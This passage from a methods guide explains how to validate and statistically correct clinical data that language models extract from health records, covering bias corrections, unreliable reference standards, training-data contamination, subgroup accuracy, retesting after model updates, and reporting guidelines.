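In the example, this is (0.0484 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.97 − 1), or 2%, the correct figure. But a small error in the specificity can change the result a lot. If the team used 98% instead of 97%, the formula would give 3.1%, and at 95% it would give a negative number. Measuring a specificity of 97% to within one point requires about 1,100 patients without the condition. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, avoids this problem by applying the formula only to reports that passed an initial screen, where positive cases are far more common.

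Prediction-powered inference combines the model's answers for all patients with human labels for a sample. To estimate prevalence, the team takes the share of all patients the model flagged and adds the reviewers' rate in the sample minus the model's rate in the same sample. If reviewers find the condition in 10 of 500 random charts and the model flagged 24 of the 500, the correction is −2.8 percentage points. A model estimate of 4.84% for all patients then falls to 2.04%.

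This removes the bias but doesn't always improve on the human labels alone. Here, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, compared with 1.2 for the 500 reviewed charts alone, because the model's false positives outnumber the real cases. The method helps more when the model is accurate. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), later versions are more efficient, and a related method, design-based supervised learning, corrects regressions that use machine-labelled text. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for such corrections and shows whether each package handles errors in outcomes, predictors or both.

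These methods require the reviewed records, but many researchers buy extracted data from a company and receive only summary figures on its accuracy. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) presents a correction these researchers can use in Cox regression, a standard method for analysing the time until an event such as death. The company regresses the true values on the extracted ones and reports the slope, and the researcher divides the estimated effect by that slope.

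For a difference in risk, the correction divides the observed difference by the slope. In the earlier example, 39.3% of flagged patients and 0.1% of unflagged patients have the condition, so the slope is 0.39. The observed difference in the risk of death is 3.9 points, and dividing it by 0.39 gives the true difference of 10 points. In Cox regression, the correction is only approximate. It works best when extraction is already accurate and is least reliable for yes/no fields. It also assumes that errors don't depend on the outcome, so it wouldn't fix the false association caused by longer notes.

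With several variables, the slope becomes a matrix, because errors in one field can be related to the true values of another. Two models can therefore have the same precision, recall and F1 but bias a study differently. For instance, one model's errors in smoking status might occur mostly in older patients' notes, while the other's are spread evenly across ages.

Sondhi uses this to criticise VALID, a framework for checking extracted cancer data introduced in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025). VALID scores accuracy, checks for implausible values, and compares the results of the same analysis on extracted and human-collected data. The data company Flatiron Health used it to compare a model from Anthropic with two human abstractors. According to Medical Economics (2025), the model's data gave nearly identical estimates of how long patients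 lived without their cancer progressing. Sondhi accepts that VALID is the most complete framework of its kind but argues that agreement on one survival curve doesn't guarantee accurate results in a study that adjusts for several extracted variables. Agreement is still strong evidence that the extracted data is reliable for the particular analysis tested.

### When the reference standard is wrong

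All these calculations treat the reviewers' labels as correct, although reviewers often disagree. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians judged answers to questions about health records, and the kappa between each pair was only 0.54 to 0.61.

Even when two reviewers agree, a third may not. For *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of omissions from clinical summaries, two clinicians and GPT-5-mini labelled the same 300 sentences. In 58 cases, the clinicians gave the same label and the model gave a different one. A third reviewer, working blind, chose the model's label in 26 of those cases (45%). A study with only two reviewers would have counted all 58 as model errors. The third reviewer may also be wrong, and *OmitEHR* suggests that most of the remaining disagreements involve sentences on the border between two labels.

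Billing codes are a cheaper reference standard than chart review, but they leave out a lot. *Evaluating Large Language model against Structured EHR Diagnoses* (2026), a poster from the symposium of the health data research network OHDSI, compares a model's output with coded diagnoses. *Augmenting Structured Diagnoses through Effective Use of Pre-trained Large Language Models* makes the same kind of comparison in patients up to 21 years old and adds an expert review of 130 notes. Only 18.7% of exact codes appeared in both the coded diagnoses and the output of its model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

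| Compared with expert review | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, exact code | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Coded diagnoses, exact code | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS, right category | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Coded diagnoses, right category | 0.94 | 0.43 |

At these rates, for every 100 diagnoses the expert found, the record would contain about 29 codes, 27 of them correct, and the model would return about 58 diagnoses, 49 of them correct. A study that used the codes as its reference standard could count at most 29 of the model's 58 answers as correct, so it would measure the model's precision as 50% or less, compared with 84% when measured against the expert's review. The model still missed half of the expert's diagnoses, though it more often missed those the expert considered less important or less certain.

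Prescription records have a similar weakness. *Auditable LLM Curation of Clinical Notes Refines GLP-1 Initiation, Persistence Ascertainment* (2026) points out that a prescription may show what a doctor intended rather than what the patient took. A model that correctly reads "never started the injections" in a note would seem wrong if checked against the prescription record.

Human chart reviewers also miss things. The model in *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* found an outcome that the human reviewers had overlooked. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, people who checked a model's answers produced more accurate data than people who reviewed the charts without one. Teams should therefore re-examine the record when the model and the reference standard disagree, and in some cases where they agree.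 Checking only the disagreements would reveal reference errors that count against the model but miss errors that the two share.

### Notes the model may have seen

A model may do unusually well on public test notes because it was trained on them. Labrak, Rouvier and Dufour (2023), in *A Zero-shot and Few-shot Study of Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT on public medical datasets and acknowledged that they could not guarantee it had never seen them. They did not test it on two clinical datasets because its use was not allowed there. Such restrictions make it less likely that a company trained a model on the notes, but outsiders can't confirm this.

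Mese and colleagues ask researchers to state when a dataset became public, because a model with a later training cutoff may have seen it. The 2010 i2b2 notes are older than every model in this field. Exposure matters most if the training data included the human labels as well as the notes, since the model could then repeat them. A hospital can largely avoid the problem by testing on its own recent, unpublished notes.

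### Other hospitals and smaller groups

Local notes are also the best test of whether a model will work locally. Another hospital may use different abbreviations and templates, and the condition may be more or less common there. The software that Schwethelm and colleagues used to divide summaries into sections relies on the usual headings and their order, so a hospital with a different template would need to adapt it. *Extending the Validation of Accuracy*, by Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, reports Flatiron's assessment of its approach on British prostate cancer records.

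A good overall score can also hide poor accuracy for a particular group of patients. If a random sample of 200 includes 20 people who need an interpreter, and the model makes no errors in their records, its error rate for that group could still be as high as 14%. To get a useful estimate for the group, reviewers have to deliberately sample more of these patients.

### Testing again after a change

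A validation result applies to one combination of model, prompt, schema and parsing code. Changing any of these can change the extracted data. For example, a newer Claude model missed more true "yes" answers than its predecessor.

A team should run the old and new versions on the same labelled notes and compare them answer by answer. Suppose the old version gets 188 of 200 answers right and the new one gets 178, having fixed 4 errors and introduced 14. If fixes and new errors were equally likely, a difference this large would occur only about 3% of the time. Comparing only the total scores could miss this, because their confidence intervals overlap. The team should also read the 14 new errors, because they may all be in one field.

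If a vendor can change the model without notice, the hospital needs to repeat this test on a schedule. It also needs to replace some of the notes from time to time, because prompt writers will learn which ones cause errors.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items that a medical study should report. REFINE, the 2026 checklist by Mese and colleagues, has 44 items and gives more detail on prompts and testing.

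| Topic | TRIPOD-LLM | REFINE |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and last training date, plus the date of use for closed models | Exact version, release date and training cutoff |
| Prompt | How researchers designed it and which data they used | Full text, version history and confirmation that no test data influenced it |
| Human labels | Number of annotators, share of data with more than one, and their agreement | Number and qualifications of annotators, and how they settled disagreements |
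| Errors | Presence and type of errors, for some tasks | Types of error, with rates such as hallucination and omission |
| Groups of patients | Discussion of fairness | Results for each relevant group |
| Model changes | Results after any update | Comparisons between versions, if relevant |

TRIPOD-LLM's item on types of error applies to tasks such as summarisation and question answering, but not to concept recognition or classification. A study that uses a model for concept recognition or classification could therefore meet the guideline without reporting how often the model invented something. Under REFINE, studies should report error rates, but its developers did not test the checklist with outside users before releasing it, and 68% of them specialise in AI for radiology.

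Many studies have omitted basic details. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to research on kidney disease and found that authors often left out how they prompted the model and that few addressed fairness. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* describes inconsistent methods and reporting in radiology.

Neither guideline sets a minimum sample size or a maximum error rate. They also don't require or recommend reporting the slopes needed for Sondhi's correction, so a researcher who buys extracted data has to ask the company for them.
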